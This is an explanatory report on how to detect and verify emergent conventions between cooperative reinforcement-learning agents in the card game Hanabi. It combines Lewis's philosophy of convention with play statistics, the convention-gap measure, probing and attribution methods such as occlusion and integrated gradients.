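# Connecting attribution and probing to identify emergent conventions in cooperative agents

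## What a convention is and what attribution and probes measure

In cooperative reinforcement learning, several agents learn by trial and error to raise a shared score. An agent is a program, usually a neural network, that takes in what it can observe and picks an action. Training adjusts the network to make actions that led to reward more likely. Agents that train together often develop private habits, which researchers call conventions, where one agent makes a move and another responds in a way that the rules of the task don't explain. Conventions are hard to confirm because anyone who watches two agents for long enough will see patterns that look like conventions, and a trained network comes with no list of what its moves mean.

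Attribution methods score how much each input contributed to an action. Probes are small classifiers that predict a chosen property from a network's internal activity. Both can help identify conventions, but only if the analyst first has fairly strict criteria for what counts as one.

### Lewis's definition

Discussions of convention usually start with the philosopher David Lewis, whose *Convention* (1969) begins with coordination problems. In these situations, each person's best choice depends on what the others choose, and more than one combination of choices would suit everybody. One of Lewis's examples comes from his hometown of Oberlin, Ohio, where local telephone calls used to cut out without warning after three minutes. One party had to call back while the other waited, and residents settled on a rule that the original caller calls back. Lewis points out that they could instead have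 settled on the called party, the older of the two, or whoever came first in the alphabet. These rules would have been slightly less convenient, since the original caller may still remember the number, but any of them would have worked once enough people followed it.

His full definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out, has five clauses. A regularity R in how a population behaves in some recurring situation is a convention when:

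1. all members of the population follow R;
2. each of them expects the others to follow it;
3. their preferences about the possible combinations of actions are roughly the same;
4. each wants the whole population to follow R, so long as no more than one person departs from it;
5. there is some other regularity R′, which nobody could follow at the same time as R, and each would want the whole population to follow R′ if no more than one person departed from that.

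All of this must also be common knowledge: everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on up.

The fifth clause, which requires a workable alternative, matters most for trained agents. Everybody eats and breathes, but these are not conventions because they have no such alternative. Lewis's example is that no humanly possible language relies on ultrasonic whistles, so it is not by convention that Welsh speakers do without them. Lewis requires only that people would be ready to do their part in the alternative if the others did, so it does not have to be equally good.

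*Convention for One Thought* (2026) still describes this account as arguably the received view, although nearly every clause has its critics. The account is hard to apply to neural networks because it requires expectations and common knowledge, and it is far from clear what it would take for a card-playing network to know that its partner knows something. Tyler Burge raised a related worry in 1975, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts. He imagined an isolated society whose members believe, as a matter of religion, that theirs is the only possible language. Burge argued that they still speak it by convention, because the arbitrariness lies in their history and situation, not in their beliefs. *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences* (Köster, McKee and colleagues, 2020) provides something like a computational version. Its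 24 simulated agents preferred different colours of berry and learned only by gradually updating the value of past behaviour, without planning. They still came to coordinate on planting one colour, even when that went against some agents' preferences.

So it seems reasonable to drop the clauses of the definition about mental states and keep the rest. A convention among trained agents is then a regularity in how partners act and respond that solves a coordination problem and could have been different.

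### Hanabi and the red hint

Much of the research on such conventions uses Hanabi, a cooperative card game that *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) proposed as a benchmark. Each of the two to five players can see everyone's cards except their own. With two players, each holds five cards. The deck has 50 cards in five colours (red, green, blue, yellow and white), and each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. The team tries to build one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 25 points.

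On each turn a player plays a card, discards one, or gives a hint. A hint names a colour or a rank and points out every card in one partner's hand that matches it. Players may not hint a colour or rank that the partner does not hold. Each hint uses one of the team's eight information tokens, and the team gets a token back by discarding a card or completing a stack. The team loses one of its three lives when a player plays a card that does not fit on any stack. Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game, which is too few to identify both the colour and the rank of all 25 cards it needs to play, so players have a reason to make each hint convey more than its literal content.

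Part of what a hint conveys follows from the rules. If a hint tells a player that her fourth card is red, she also learns that her other four are not. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) calls this literal information "grounded information", and it holds whatever the partner's habits are. The paper also gives a simple example of a hint that conveys more. If two partners have agreed to name a card's colour only when the card is playable, then "green" also means "playable".

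In that case the extra meaning concerns the card the hint points at, but it can also concern a different card. Suppose two partners follow an invented rule that *a red hint means play your second card*. The receiver has one red card, in fourth position, and a white 1 in second position, and nobody has started the white stack. When the sender hints red, the receiver literally learns only that its second card isn't red, which is almost no reason to play it. It follows the rule and plays the card anyway, and the team scores a point. The rule would work just as well with blue instead of red, or the third card instead of the second, as long as both partners used the same version.

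*Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives a blue hint that means "play the first card from the left" as an example of what agents easily learn. In experiments reported in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020), one agent hinted a particular colour to get the partner it had trained with to discard its first card. A separately trained partner took the same hint as a cue to play its second card.

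By contrast, playing a card that earlier hints have fully identified as the next one needed is a skill. It is a regularity that helps the team, but any competent agent does it with any partner because the task requires it. Skill also accounts for much of a good score. Agents trained by off-belief learning, a method that stops them relying on a partner's habits, still averaged 20.92 points in the experiments of Hu and colleagues. A high score by itself is therefore poor evidence of convention.

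Some cases fall in between. Bard and colleagues observe that even human beginners hint at playable cards, and confidently play cards that a hint has only partly identified. Most newcomers seem to arrive unaided at the rule "a hinted card is a card to play", although "keep this one" would also work as a meaning. Some philosophers would call this rule conventional to a low degree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes work by Cailin O'Connor that measures arbitrariness on a continuum, by how likely a solution was to emerge. Using red to mean "second card" is near the arbitrary end.

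### Seeds, partners and memory

Most of these agents learn by self-play, in which one learning process controls every player and improves their joint result. An agent therefore only ever plays with the partner it trained with. Each training run starts from a seed, a number that fixes the network's random starting weights and usually the other random choices made during training. With a different seed, the same method may produce agents that play differently.

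In a toy game from the other-play paper, two players each choose one of ten levers. If they choose the same lever, they score 1 point for any of nine levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Hu and colleagues ran self-play from 30 seeds, and the agents learned to score the full point with their own partners. They failed in cross-play, which pairs agents from separate training runs, because nothing in the game favours any one of the nine better levers over the others.

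In the same paper, Hanabi agents of one type averaged 23.97 points in self-play and 2.52 in cross-play. This gap may not be due to seed alone, because the twelve agents also had four different network architectures. In another set, the agents differed only in seed, and the one the researchers picked for its cross-play scores got 23.99 in self-play and 20.99 with the others. Different seeds don't guarantee incompatible conventions, but they can be enough to produce them. *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (2023) describes 30 self-play runs on a miniature Hanabi, identical except for their random initialisation, which settled on different conventions and miscoordinated when paired.

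Many Hanabi agents are also recurrent, meaning the network carries a memory from one turn to the next. The hidden state is a long list of numbers representing the network's internal activity at a given moment, including that memory. One kind of agent in *The Hanabi Challenge*, for example, has two recurrent layers of 256 units each. The standard Hanabi software gives agents a running record of what past hints have literally revealed, so they don't need to remember it. But the record leaves out conventional meanings, such as "red means second card". If a receiver waits a turn or two before acting on such a hint, the hidden state is the most likely place for the extra meaning to be stored.

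### What each tool misses

Both tools apply to a trained network without changing its design. Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2025), in *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argue for wider use of such methods in a field where they consider interpretability work still "anecdotal".

Attribution assigns each input a share of the credit for one of the network's outputs, such as its preference for playing the second card. Some methods alter the inputs and measure how the output changes. The simplest method, occlusion, does this by deleting an input, such as the red hint, from what the agent observes and measuring how far the preference falls. Other methods use gradients, which measure how steeply the output responds to a tiny change in each input, or pass the credit backwards through the network layer by layer.

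If it falls a long way, the hint affected the action. But the receiver could be treating red as "your second card is playable" or as "your second card is a 1", or it could have learned to play the second card after red without representing anything about the card. An agent with no convention could also give this result. If an earlier hint had shown that the second card was a 1, the red stack was empty, and the red hint marked that card as red, the two hints would identify it as the red 1, and the agent would play it on literal information alone.

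To build a probe, the analyst records hidden states over many games, labels each with some fact, such as whether the receiver's second card is playable, and trains a small classifier to predict the label from the hidden state. If the classifier does well on games it has not seen, the hidden states contain that information, but the agent may not use it. Some of the agents in the other-play paper were also trained to predict whether a card was playable, discardable or unknown. That task rewards a network for holding information about playability, so a probe for playability would very probably succeed on these agents, but its success would not show whether their next move depended on that information. A probe can also succeed because ordinary hints and discards had already revealed the answer.

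Poupart and colleagues acknowledge that methods of this kind often yield measures with limited predictive power, and they mention the known shortcomings of saliency maps (attribution drawn as a picture of the input). Their position paper has no experiments, so it doesn't show how often attribution or probing gives misleading results on cooperative agents.

### Four claims in one

The statement "These agents use red to mean *play your second card*" combines four claims, and it is easy to treat evidence for one as evidence for all four.

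1. The signal carries more than literal information. After red hints the receiver plays its second card, and succeeds more often than it could on what the hint guarantees. Records of play bear on this, for instance through the convention gap, which subtracts the actual failure rate from the one that literal information predicts. The analyst does not yet need to open the network.
2. The receiver encodes the extra content. This is the probe's job. The hidden state after a red hint should predict whether the second card is playable, and do so better than the literal information can.
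3. The receiver's action depends on that content. Attribution goes part of the way, since it can show that the hint mattered to the action. It can't show that the hint worked *through* the content which the probe picked up. For that the analyst has to intervene, by changing the hidden state and checking whether the action changes with it.
4. Another training run could have settled on a different rule. Neither tool can establish this from a single run. It takes agents from other runs, together with cross-play or a direct comparison of what their signals mean.

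The fourth claim is what makes the rule a convention in Lewis's sense, and it depends on which other runs the analyst looks at. Bard and colleagues trained two kinds of agent, recurrent and Rainbow. Runs of the recurrent kind reached similar scores with different rules. In one run, a hint of any colour led the partner to discard its fourth card between 37 and 45 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent of moves overall. In another, different colours signalled different cards to play. The Rainbow agents had no memory beyond the last action, and their runs came out nearly alike: the agents mostly hinted ranks, typically to mark the newest card as playable. The game doesn't force this rule on competent players, because among the recurrent agents rank hints marked cards in different positions from one run to the next. An analyst who compared only Rainbow agents might well conclude that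 it does.

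## Finding candidate conventions in play

The analyst has to draw a hypothesis from records of play. A probe needs a label to predict, such as "the second card is playable", and attribution needs a particular action to explain, so the analyst has to start with a fairly specific guess about which signal prompts which response.

### Tables of actions and responses

The simplest way to get such a guess is to count which actions tend to follow which. A player in two-player Hanabi has 20 possible actions: play or discard any of five cards, or hint any of five colours or five ranks. Bard and colleagues tabulated how often each action came immediately after each of the partner's actions. The rows of such a table show one player's last action, the columns show the partner's reply, and an extra line shows how common each action is overall. A reply that is much more common after one signal than overall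 is a candidate convention.

One example is the fourth-card discard that colour hints prompted in one of the recurrent agents. The choice of colour over rank seems to matter, because after rank hints the same agent discarded its fourth card at most 18 per cent of the time, less than half as often as after any colour hint. Both kinds of hint use up a token, which a discard recovers, so the need for tokens doesn't seem to explain the difference. Another candidate in the table doesn't involve hints. When one player discarded its newest card, the partner played its own fourth card 42 per cent of the time, but it almost never did so after a discard from any other position.

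Other entries are harder to interpret. After a hint of rank 1, this agent played its newest card 64 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent of moves overall. That could be a convention, but every 1 is playable early in the game, so an agent that had just drawn a 1 and learned its rank would play it on literal information alone. The table is not enough to tell these cases apart, because it omits which cards the hint pointed at and what the receiver already knew. It also covers only the next move, so it misses any response that comes a turn later.

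Rainbow agents trained from different seeds agree closely, unlike the recurrent agents. After hints of ranks 1 to 4, one Rainbow agent played its newest card 37 to 52 per cent of the time and another 43 to 54 per cent. Bard and colleagues suspect that Rainbow's short memory limits it to fewer possible strategies, and that heavy random exploration early in training may start every run from nearly the same estimates of each action's value.

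### What a loss of score shows

Cross-play is a quicker way to detect that runs differ. *ConventionPlay* (2026) treats a convention as a set of policies (agents' complete rules for choosing actions) that can all cooperate with one another. It identifies these sets from a cross-play matrix, which records the score each agent gets with every other agent. The sets may overlap, since an adaptable agent can cooperate with more than one group.

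Such a grid sorts agents into groups but doesn't show the rule each group follows. In a small game from Hu and colleagues, Alice knows whether a pet is a cat or a dog, and she can switch on a light that Bob sees. Bob guesses the animal, and the pair gains 10 points if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong. When Hu and colleagues paired agents from ten self-play runs, about half the pairings scored +10 and the rest −10. The runs had split into two groups, but the grid would look the same if the groups swapped codes. Someone has to watch the agents play to learn whether "on" means cat or dog in a given group.

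The score is an even coarser measure in Hanabi. *Diverse Agents for Ad-Hoc Cooperation in Hanabi* (2019) reports that agents Bard and colleagues had independently trained scored 20 to 22 points in self-play and 0 to 5 when paired with one another. Bard and colleagues give a game zero points once the team has lost all three lives, so two agents that disagree about one common signal may do as badly as two that disagree about everything.

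A good cross-play score doesn't reliably show that agents lack conventions, either. *Evaluating the Rainbow DQN Agent in Hanabi with Unseen Partners* (2020) notes that Rainbow's strategies seem to work well across independently trained copies, and suggests that this might be a sign that they rely less on arbitrary conventions. But these same agents share a rule about rank hints, and cross-play between seeds can't expose a convention that every seed has learned.

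### Separating the task from the partner

In *On the Critical Role of Conventions in Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, Shih, Sawhney and colleagues (2021) tried to build the distinction between skill and convention into the network itself. In their simplest task, two players each pull one of several levers and score only if they pull the same good one. In some rounds only one lever is good, so any sensible partner pulls it, but in others two are good and the pair has to settle on one.

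Their agent trains with several partners at once. A single task module is shared across all of them, each partner also gets a module of its own, and the agent multiplies the two modules' outputs to get its policy with partner *i*:

πᵢ(a | s) ∝ g(a | s) · pᵢ(a | z)

Here g(a | s) is the probability that the task module gives to action *a* in situation *s*, pᵢ is the module for that partner, and *z* is a summary of the situation that the task module passes on. The work could be split between the modules in many ways that give the same policy, so training adds a penalty that pulls g towards the agent's average policy across partners. This average concentrates on one lever if only one is good, but if two are good it spreads over both, and the partner module determines which one the agent picks.

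The split helped agents adapt quickly to new partners, as the researchers intended. It also suggests a way to screen situations for conventions, since a convention could be at work where the average over many partners is spread out. People seem to carry such choices over from one task to the next. In a study of 23 human pairs, Shih and colleagues found that partners who had practised together coordinated better in a new task when the two good levers stayed the same than when they changed.

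Like cross-play, though, the method can mistake a widely shared convention for skill. It assumes that if many partners act alike in some situation, the task probably requires it, so it would count Rainbow's rule about rank hints as skill. The Hanabi experiment was also tiny, with one colour and a maximum score of 5. Shih and colleagues checked whether the task module had learned the right average for the levers, but they could not do the same for Hanabi because its optimal actions are hard to determine.

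### Training agents to read literally

Another approach is to train agents that lack conventions and compare other agents with them. Off-belief learning, a method from Hu and colleagues, separates two assumptions that self-play combines, one about who took the past actions and one about who will take the future ones. The agent interprets past actions as if a fixed base policy had produced them, and plans for a future in which everyone plays the policy it is learning.

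1. Fix a base policy. For level 1, it chooses actions at random.
2. Train a belief model on games played by the base policy. This is a network that takes in what a player has observed and predicts the player's own hidden hand.
3. Let the learning agent play. At each of its turns, draw a hand from the belief model, swap it for the real one, and work out what the agent's chosen action would lead to in this fictitious game, with the partner replying according to the policy being learned.
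4. Adjust the agent towards actions that earn more in the fictitious game.
5. To get the next level, make the finished agent the new base policy and repeat.

The value of having observed a history *h* is the average of V^π₁(τ) over complete histories τ, which include the hidden cards, drawn from B_π₀(τ | h). B_π₀ is the belief that follows from assuming that play so far followed the base policy π₀, and V^π₁ is the expected score if everyone plays the learned policy π₁ from now on.

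Level 1 interprets hints literally because a random player's choice of hint has nothing to do with which cards would be useful. For example, players could adopt the rule that a red hint means "play your second card". In the real training game, the sender might have hinted red because the second card was playable. But the learner's reward comes from a fictitious hand, which the belief model fills using games in which red hints were random. The second card is therefore no more likely to be playable than the literal information implies. Playing it usually fails, so the learner doesn't get enough reward from the rule to adopt it.

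The agent can still choose hints for their literal usefulness, because it expects its partner to act on them. In the game with the pet, Alice can also give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob can see the animal. Level-1 agents learned to do this and scored +5 with every partner.

From level 2 upwards, the belief model is based on agents that play sensibly, so an agent can infer that a partner who passes up a move that looked good saw a reason against it. Hu and colleagues prove that each base policy leads to a single learned policy for a fixed randomness setting, and their Hanabi results come close to this. Level-4 agents averaged 24.10 points when paired with themselves and 23.76 with agents from other seeds. Actions therefore gain extra meaning level by level, and that meaning is much the same from one run to the next.

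### The convention gap

In *The Convention Gap*, Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026) measure that extra meaning. Whenever a player plays a card, they use a calculation called the literal observer to find the chance that the card fails, given only what the rules guarantee. The calculation includes every hand consistent with the hints so far, taking into account what those hints ruled out about cards they didn't point at. It weights each hand by the number of ways the unseen cards could produce it, then computes the weighted share of hands in which the chosen card doesn't fit on a stack.

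Suppose hints have narrowed a card down to red or blue, and to rank 2, 3, 4 or 5. The red stack is at 1 and the blue stack is at 3. The player can also see one copy each of the red 2, red 3, red 4 and blue 3 across the partner's hand and the discards. That leaves eight unseen copies that the card could be: one each of the red 2, 3, 4 and 5 and the blue 2 and 5, and two of the blue 4. Only three of these, the red 2 and the two blue 4s, can be played successfully. If no hints constrain the player's other cards, the chance that playing the card fails is 5/8.

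Over a set of plays, the convention gap is

gap = average predicted failure probability − actual failure rate

and its unit is the percentage point. If five plays have predicted failure probabilities that average 40 per cent and one of them fails, the gap is 20 points. Fukushima and colleagues prove that the gap tends to zero over many games under three conditions: the shuffle is fair, the receiver acts only on the game record, and the partner's choices depend on the hidden cards only through their literal results. They also simulated about two million plays that met the conditions, and got a gap of −0.01 points.

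They then applied the measure to agents that Hu and colleagues released, including a fifth level that the original paper did not report, and to 425 human games from the public site hanab.live.

| Players | Predicted failure | Actual failure | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 7.8% | 6.3% | 1.57 |
| Level 2 | 15.4% | 3.0% | 12.40 |
| Level 3 | 19.1% | 2.2% | 16.91 |
| Level 4 | 22.3% | 2.5% | 19.88 |
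| Level 5 | 24.1% | 2.4% | 21.68 |
| Humans | 31.4% | 5.3% | 26.16 |

From level 2 on, the gap grows because the agents play cards that look riskier, yet the failure rate barely changes. The small gap at level 1 is not very surprising, since the level 1 agent's training makes it only approximately literal. Even a random hinter reveals a little about a hand, because it can't hint at cards that aren't there.

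The human figure comes from games that are not typical casual play, because the site's community publishes and teaches a system of conventions. A larger gap also does not mean better play, since level 5 averaged 24.16 points a game and the humans 18.52.

### The colour hint

Neither a lost score nor an average over all plays identifies a rule, but the average can be broken down by situation. Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, sorted plays into five situations according to what hints the played card had received. Each entry below gives the situation's share of plays, with its gap in points in brackets.

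| Situation of the played card | Level 1 | Level 5 | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour hint on it the turn before | 18.1% (+1.0) | 40.4% (+40.3) | 29.0% (+40.9) |
| Rank hint on it the turn before | 36.9% (+3.7) | 24.3% (+11.9) | 24.5% (+20.1) |
| Hinted earlier | 40.6% (+1.3) | 33.7% (+6.4) | 41.1% (+16.8) |
| Never hinted, newest card | 2.0% (−13.9) | 0.8% (+23.5) | 2.9% (+48.8) |
| Never hinted, older card | 2.3% (−9.8) | 0.7% (+18.3) | 2.5% (+43.2) |

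At level 5, most of the gap between expected and actual failure rates comes from playing a card immediately after a colour hint about it. The hint gives no rank, so these plays look reckless. On literal information they should fail 41.1 per cent of the time, but they fail 0.8 per cent of the time, a difference of 40.3 points. They make up 40.4 per cent of all plays, so they contribute about 0.404 × 40.3, or 16.3 points, roughly 75 per cent of the level's total gap of 21.68.

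The candidate rule, that a colour hint marks a card as playable, is specific enough to test. Fukushima and Puphal think the step-by-step adoption of this one rule accounts, to a first approximation, for the rise from level 1 to level 5. The later work takes its terms from the rule. The signal is a colour hint on a card of unknown rank, the content is "this card is playable", and the response is to play it.

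Fukushima and Puphal also divided the plays more finely. They described each play by six features, including the card's hint history, its position in the hand and the time since its last hint, and used the data to decide which combinations should be separate categories. The largest gaps at level 5, at 62.2 points, were for cards that had received only a colour hint and that the player had held for at least a turn before playing. The table above counts these plays under "hinted earlier", where the gap is only 6.4 points because that group also includes much safer plays. The rule therefore seems to depend more on what the player knows about the card than on how recent the hint is. This fits with the finding that when the researchers blocked the immediate play, many of the blocked plays were made later.

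### Finding categories on one half and scoring them on the other

Deriving the categories from the data produced between 303 and 374 distinct combinations of features at each level. With that many, some will show a large gap by luck. If an analyst picks the most striking combinations and reports their gaps from the same plays used to pick them, those gaps will partly reflect luck.

Fukushima and Puphal therefore split the games in half. They used one half to define the categories, merging any that were too rare to measure, and calculated every reported gap for those categories on the other half. A pattern that appeared by chance in the first half would not be expected to recur in the second. They split by game rather than by play because plays in the same game share a deck and a history, so the two halves would otherwise not be independent. The researchers had fixed the five broad situations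 in advance, so the figures for those situations use all the plays.

The split guards only against chance. If a real pattern has some cause other than convention, it will appear in both halves.

### The finesse

Humans and level-5 agents have almost the same gap on fresh colour hints. They differ most when a player responds to a hint about one card by playing another. The Hanab.live community calls this a finesse and teaches players to play the other card from an agreed position. The invented rule about red hints and second cards works similarly.

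In the human games, players 193 times played a card that had never been hinted straight after a colour hint on a different card. The literal observer predicts failure 69.6 per cent of the time, but the actual rate was 5.7 per cent, a gap of 63.9 points. Level 5 rarely makes such plays, and its gap on them is only 6.1 points. A second collection from the same site, with no games in common with the first, shows the same human pattern. Because the players all come from one community, these results support the claim that this community has the convention, but not that Hanabi players in general do.

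Fukushima and Puphal suggest, as one interpretation, that off-belief learning may be unable to express a hint of this kind, because an agent at each level takes a hint on one card to carry only the information that the level below would have put into it. The finesse shows how easily a search can miss a real rule. It accounts for about 2 per cent of human plays, so it adds little to the total gap, and a table of actions and responses would reveal the finesse only if it recorded which card the hint pointed at.

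### Helpful partners

A positive gap can also arise without a private agreement. Fukushima and colleagues point out that a partner who hints playable cards produces one, because the choice of hint then depends on the hidden cards. In their simulations, the gap was 15.5 points when the sender hinted playable cards and the receiver played the hinted card. When people played with Intentional, a program that chooses hints according to what it wants the human to do, the human plays had a gap of 20.2 points, even though the median participant played only two games, which leaves little time to develop a convention with a particular partner.

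This matters for the colour hint, since "a hinted card is a card to play" is close to what a beginner would assume. Games between agents of different levels give a rough idea of how much of the gap helpfulness explains. When a level-5 agent received colour hints from a level-1 partner, which hints for literal usefulness, its immediate plays failed 13.3 per cent of the time and the gap fell from about 40 points to 14.1, so a sender that doesn't follow the rule still produces perhaps a third of the gap. The comparison is inexact because the agent also chose less risky cards to play in those games.

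Comparing seeds can't show that the colour rule is arbitrary, because off-belief learning leads them to much the same policy, so comparing training methods is more informative. Hu and colleagues report that agents trained with other-play, which discourages conventions that depend on interchangeable labels such as colours, consistently learned to use rank hints to get a card played. These agents averaged 24.14 points in self-play, about the same as level 4 of off-belief learning. Level-4 agents scored 14.46 when paired with an other-play agent and 21.78 when paired with an agent whose early training rewarded colour hints. A rank rule therefore seems to work about as well as a colour rule if both partners use it.

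## Measuring which inputs drive an agent's response

Records of play suggest that level-5 agents treat a colour hint on a card of unknown rank as a cue to play it, but they don't establish that the hint itself triggers the play. For example, senders may tend to hint colours when the stacks are low, and the receiver's network may be responding to the low stacks. Attribution can help distinguish between these explanations for individual decisions. The result depends on four choices: which output to explain, which inputs to count as the signal, what to compare the signal with, and how far back in the game to look.

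### Which output to explain

A policy network ends with one number for each action, its logit. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities:

π(a) = exp(z_a) / Σ_b exp(z_b)

Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Suppose a red hint adds 3 to every logit. An attribution for the "play the second card" logit alone will give the hint a large score, even though the hint made no difference to what the agent did. Attributing the difference between two logits, such as "play the second card" minus "discard the first", avoids this problem. This difference equals the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, and using it requires the analyst to state which alternative the agent passed up.

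Rainbow and similar agents instead estimate a value for each action, which is roughly the score they expect after taking it. A useful hint could easily raise all these values together, because it helps whatever the receiver does next. *Explain Your Move* (2019) introduced SARFA, a method that alters inputs and measures effects specific to the chosen action. It needs only the action values, so it works on the chess program Stockfish as well as on trained agents. One of its tests checked whether it picked out the chess pieces that people consider relevant, but not whether those pieces drove the program's move.

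### Which inputs count as the signal

In the standard Hanabi software, a red hint appears in at least two parts of the receiver's input, the description of the partner's last action and the running record of what hints have revealed about each card. Both consist of many zeros and ones. If the analyst scores each number separately, the hint's effect may be divided into many small scores. If the analyst deletes only one copy of the hint, the other remains in the input.

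It makes sense to score the two copies of a hint, one in the record and one in the last-action description, as a group, but the choice of group changes what the score measures. Deleting both copies measures the hint's total effect, including its literal information. Deleting only the last-action description leaves the literal information in the record, so any change in the output comes from the hint as a recent event. This narrower deletion is more informative for a rule such as "a red hint means play your second card", because the record doesn't contain the instruction to play.

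### Three ways to score an input

Let x be the network's input and f(x) the output to explain. Gradient saliency is the size of the gradient for input i:

Gᵢ(x) = |∂f(x) / ∂xᵢ|

Integrated gradients add up the gradient along a straight path from a baseline input x′ to the actual input x:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + t(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dt

The scores for all the inputs sum to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. In practice, the analyst averages the gradient at multiple points along the path.

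Occlusion replaces a group of inputs S to give an altered input x̃. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence scores the resulting change across all actions at once:

O_S(x) = Σ_a π(a | x) · log [π(a | x) / π(a | x̃)]

A small example shows how far these scores can differ. Suppose an agent plays a card with probability σ(8s − 4), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ) and s is the strength of a signal, from 0 (absent) to 1 (present).

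| Signal strength s | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of playing | 0.018 | 0.119 | 0.500 | 0.881 | 0.982 |
| Gradient | 0.14 | 0.84 | 2.00 | 0.84 | 0.14 |

At s = 1 the gradient is 8 × 0.982 × 0.018, or about 0.14. Integrated gradients from 0 to 1 give 0.982 − 0.018, or about 0.96. Averaging the gradient at only the last four points in the table gives 0.955.

The two scores differ because of saturation. At s = 1 the probability is close to its ceiling, so a slightly weaker signal would hardly change it. Most of the rise happens around s = 0.5, which a gradient taken at s = 1 does not capture. The gradient is 0.14 whether the signal is absent (s = 0) or present (s = 1).

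The result also depends on which output the analyst explains. If it is the log-odds of playing, the function is 8s − 4, its gradient is 8 everywhere, and both methods give 8. But units inside a real network can also saturate, so explaining logits doesn't always solve the problem.

Integrated gradients don't always solve it either. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) proves that, for methods satisfying completeness and a few other common requirements, there is a limit on how much the scores can differ from the gradient times the change in input. This limit depends on how sharply the function curves. The function in the example curves sharply, so the limit allows a large difference. When a function is nearly straight, integrated gradients add little to the plain gradient.

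In the same example, if the only options are to play or not to play, removing the signal gives a KL divergence of 3.86. It would also be 3.86 if removing the signal had made the agent start playing the card, because KL divergence measures the size of a change in policy but not its direction. An analyst who uses KL divergence should also report the change in the logit gap for the candidate response.

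Hints are discrete, so a gradient, which measures the effect of a tiny change in an input, has no clear meaning for them. Gradients are better suited to continuous inputs, such as positions and speeds, and to quick scans, since one backward pass through the network scores every input. Integrated gradients are most useful for dividing an effect among many inputs. They can start and end at real game positions, but the path between them passes through fractions of a hint, which never occurred in training. Occlusion compares two complete inputs, and if the replacement is a legal move, the agent could have encountered both. That makes occlusion the best default for hints, although it takes an extra run of the network for each group of inputs replaced.

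Occlusion can still miss a signal that appears twice. Suppose an agent plays a card if either copy of a hint is present. Deleting one copy changes nothing, so occlusion scores each copy zero, while integrated gradients can give each half the credit. If the agent needs both copies, deleting either one stops the play, but integrated gradients can again give each half the credit. To tell these cases apart, the analyst has to delete the copies separately and together.

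Besides deleting the signal, it helps to delete everything else and keep only the signal. Kailas, Jain and Ravichandar (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving Graph-based Explanation Methods for Multi-Agent Coordination*, use both kinds of deletion to judge explanations that pick out the most influential communication links in a team. The chosen links were necessary if cutting them changes the output a lot, and sufficient if keeping only those links barely changes it.

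### What to compare the signal with

Integrated gradients and occlusion both need a baseline, and "no hint" is a poor choice when silence carries meaning. Suppose the agents in the pet game use a lit lamp to mean "cat" and an unlit one to mean "dog". If the baseline is an unlit lamp, then on every dog round the lamp's input equals its baseline. The factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) is therefore zero, and integrated gradients assign the lamp zero attribution even though Bob relies on it just as much when it is off.

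Hanabi has a similar problem, since a player who doesn't hint has to play or discard, and the partner may infer something from that choice. Analysts often represent "no hint" with a block of zeros. Every turn after the first has a previous action, so zeros in its place describe a position that can't occur, and the network's output for that position could be almost anything.

A legal alternative move makes a better baseline. Replacing a red hint with a blue one tests whether the colour matters, and replacing it with a discard tests whether hinting matters at all. For the level-5 rule, a rank hint on the same card would show whether the agent treats colour differently from rank, although it also changes what the receiver knows about the card. The analyst has to check that the sender could have made the new move and update the record of revealed information to match it.

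*What are you saying?* (Meli, Morasso and colleagues, 2025) defines the baseline as an input for which the network favours no action over any other. This baseline is neutral in that sense, but a partner might never send such a message.

### How far back to look

In a recurrent agent, an old hint reaches the output through the hidden state, a route that Wang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade*, follow with the chain rule:

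∂Q(ŝₙ, a) / ∂oₜ = ∂Q(ŝₙ, a) / ∂ŝₙ · ∂ŝₙ / ∂oₜ

Here oₜ is the observation at time t, ŝₙ is what the memory passes to the policy at a later time n, and Q is the value of action a. For each past observation, they add up the sizes of these gradients over all actions and divide by the total for the whole episode, which gives that observation's share of the influence on the final decision.

Researchers trained seven memory architectures on simple video games, each with a version in which the current screen shows everything the agent needs. In those versions, only the last part of the episode should influence the agent's response, but every architecture in every game spread the influence across the whole episode, including history that no longer mattered.

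A positive score for an old hint is weak evidence that the agent remembers what the hint meant. The analyst needs a comparison, such as the score of an equally old hint about a card that has since left the hand. The attribution window should include moves before the latest one, because level-5 agents can act on a colour hint after a delay. Scores over time can suggest which moments to decode.

To occlude an old hint in a recurrent agent, the analyst changes the hint and runs the network forward again from that turn. If the later observations stay the same, any change in the final action comes through memory. However, the later moves may no longer make sense, and the record of revealed information will still contain the original hint unless the analyst edits it too. If the game instead continues from the altered hint, the moves make sense, but the players may end up in a completely different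 position. Wang and colleagues also show that unfamiliar observations can contaminate an agent's memory and disturb its actions much later, which is another reason not to replace a hint with zeros.

### Saliency maps in Atari games

Researchers used saliency maps to explain game-playing agents for several years before anyone tested many of the explanations. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) found 11 papers that used these maps to make a total of 46 claims about agents' behaviour. Only three of the claims came with further experimental evidence.

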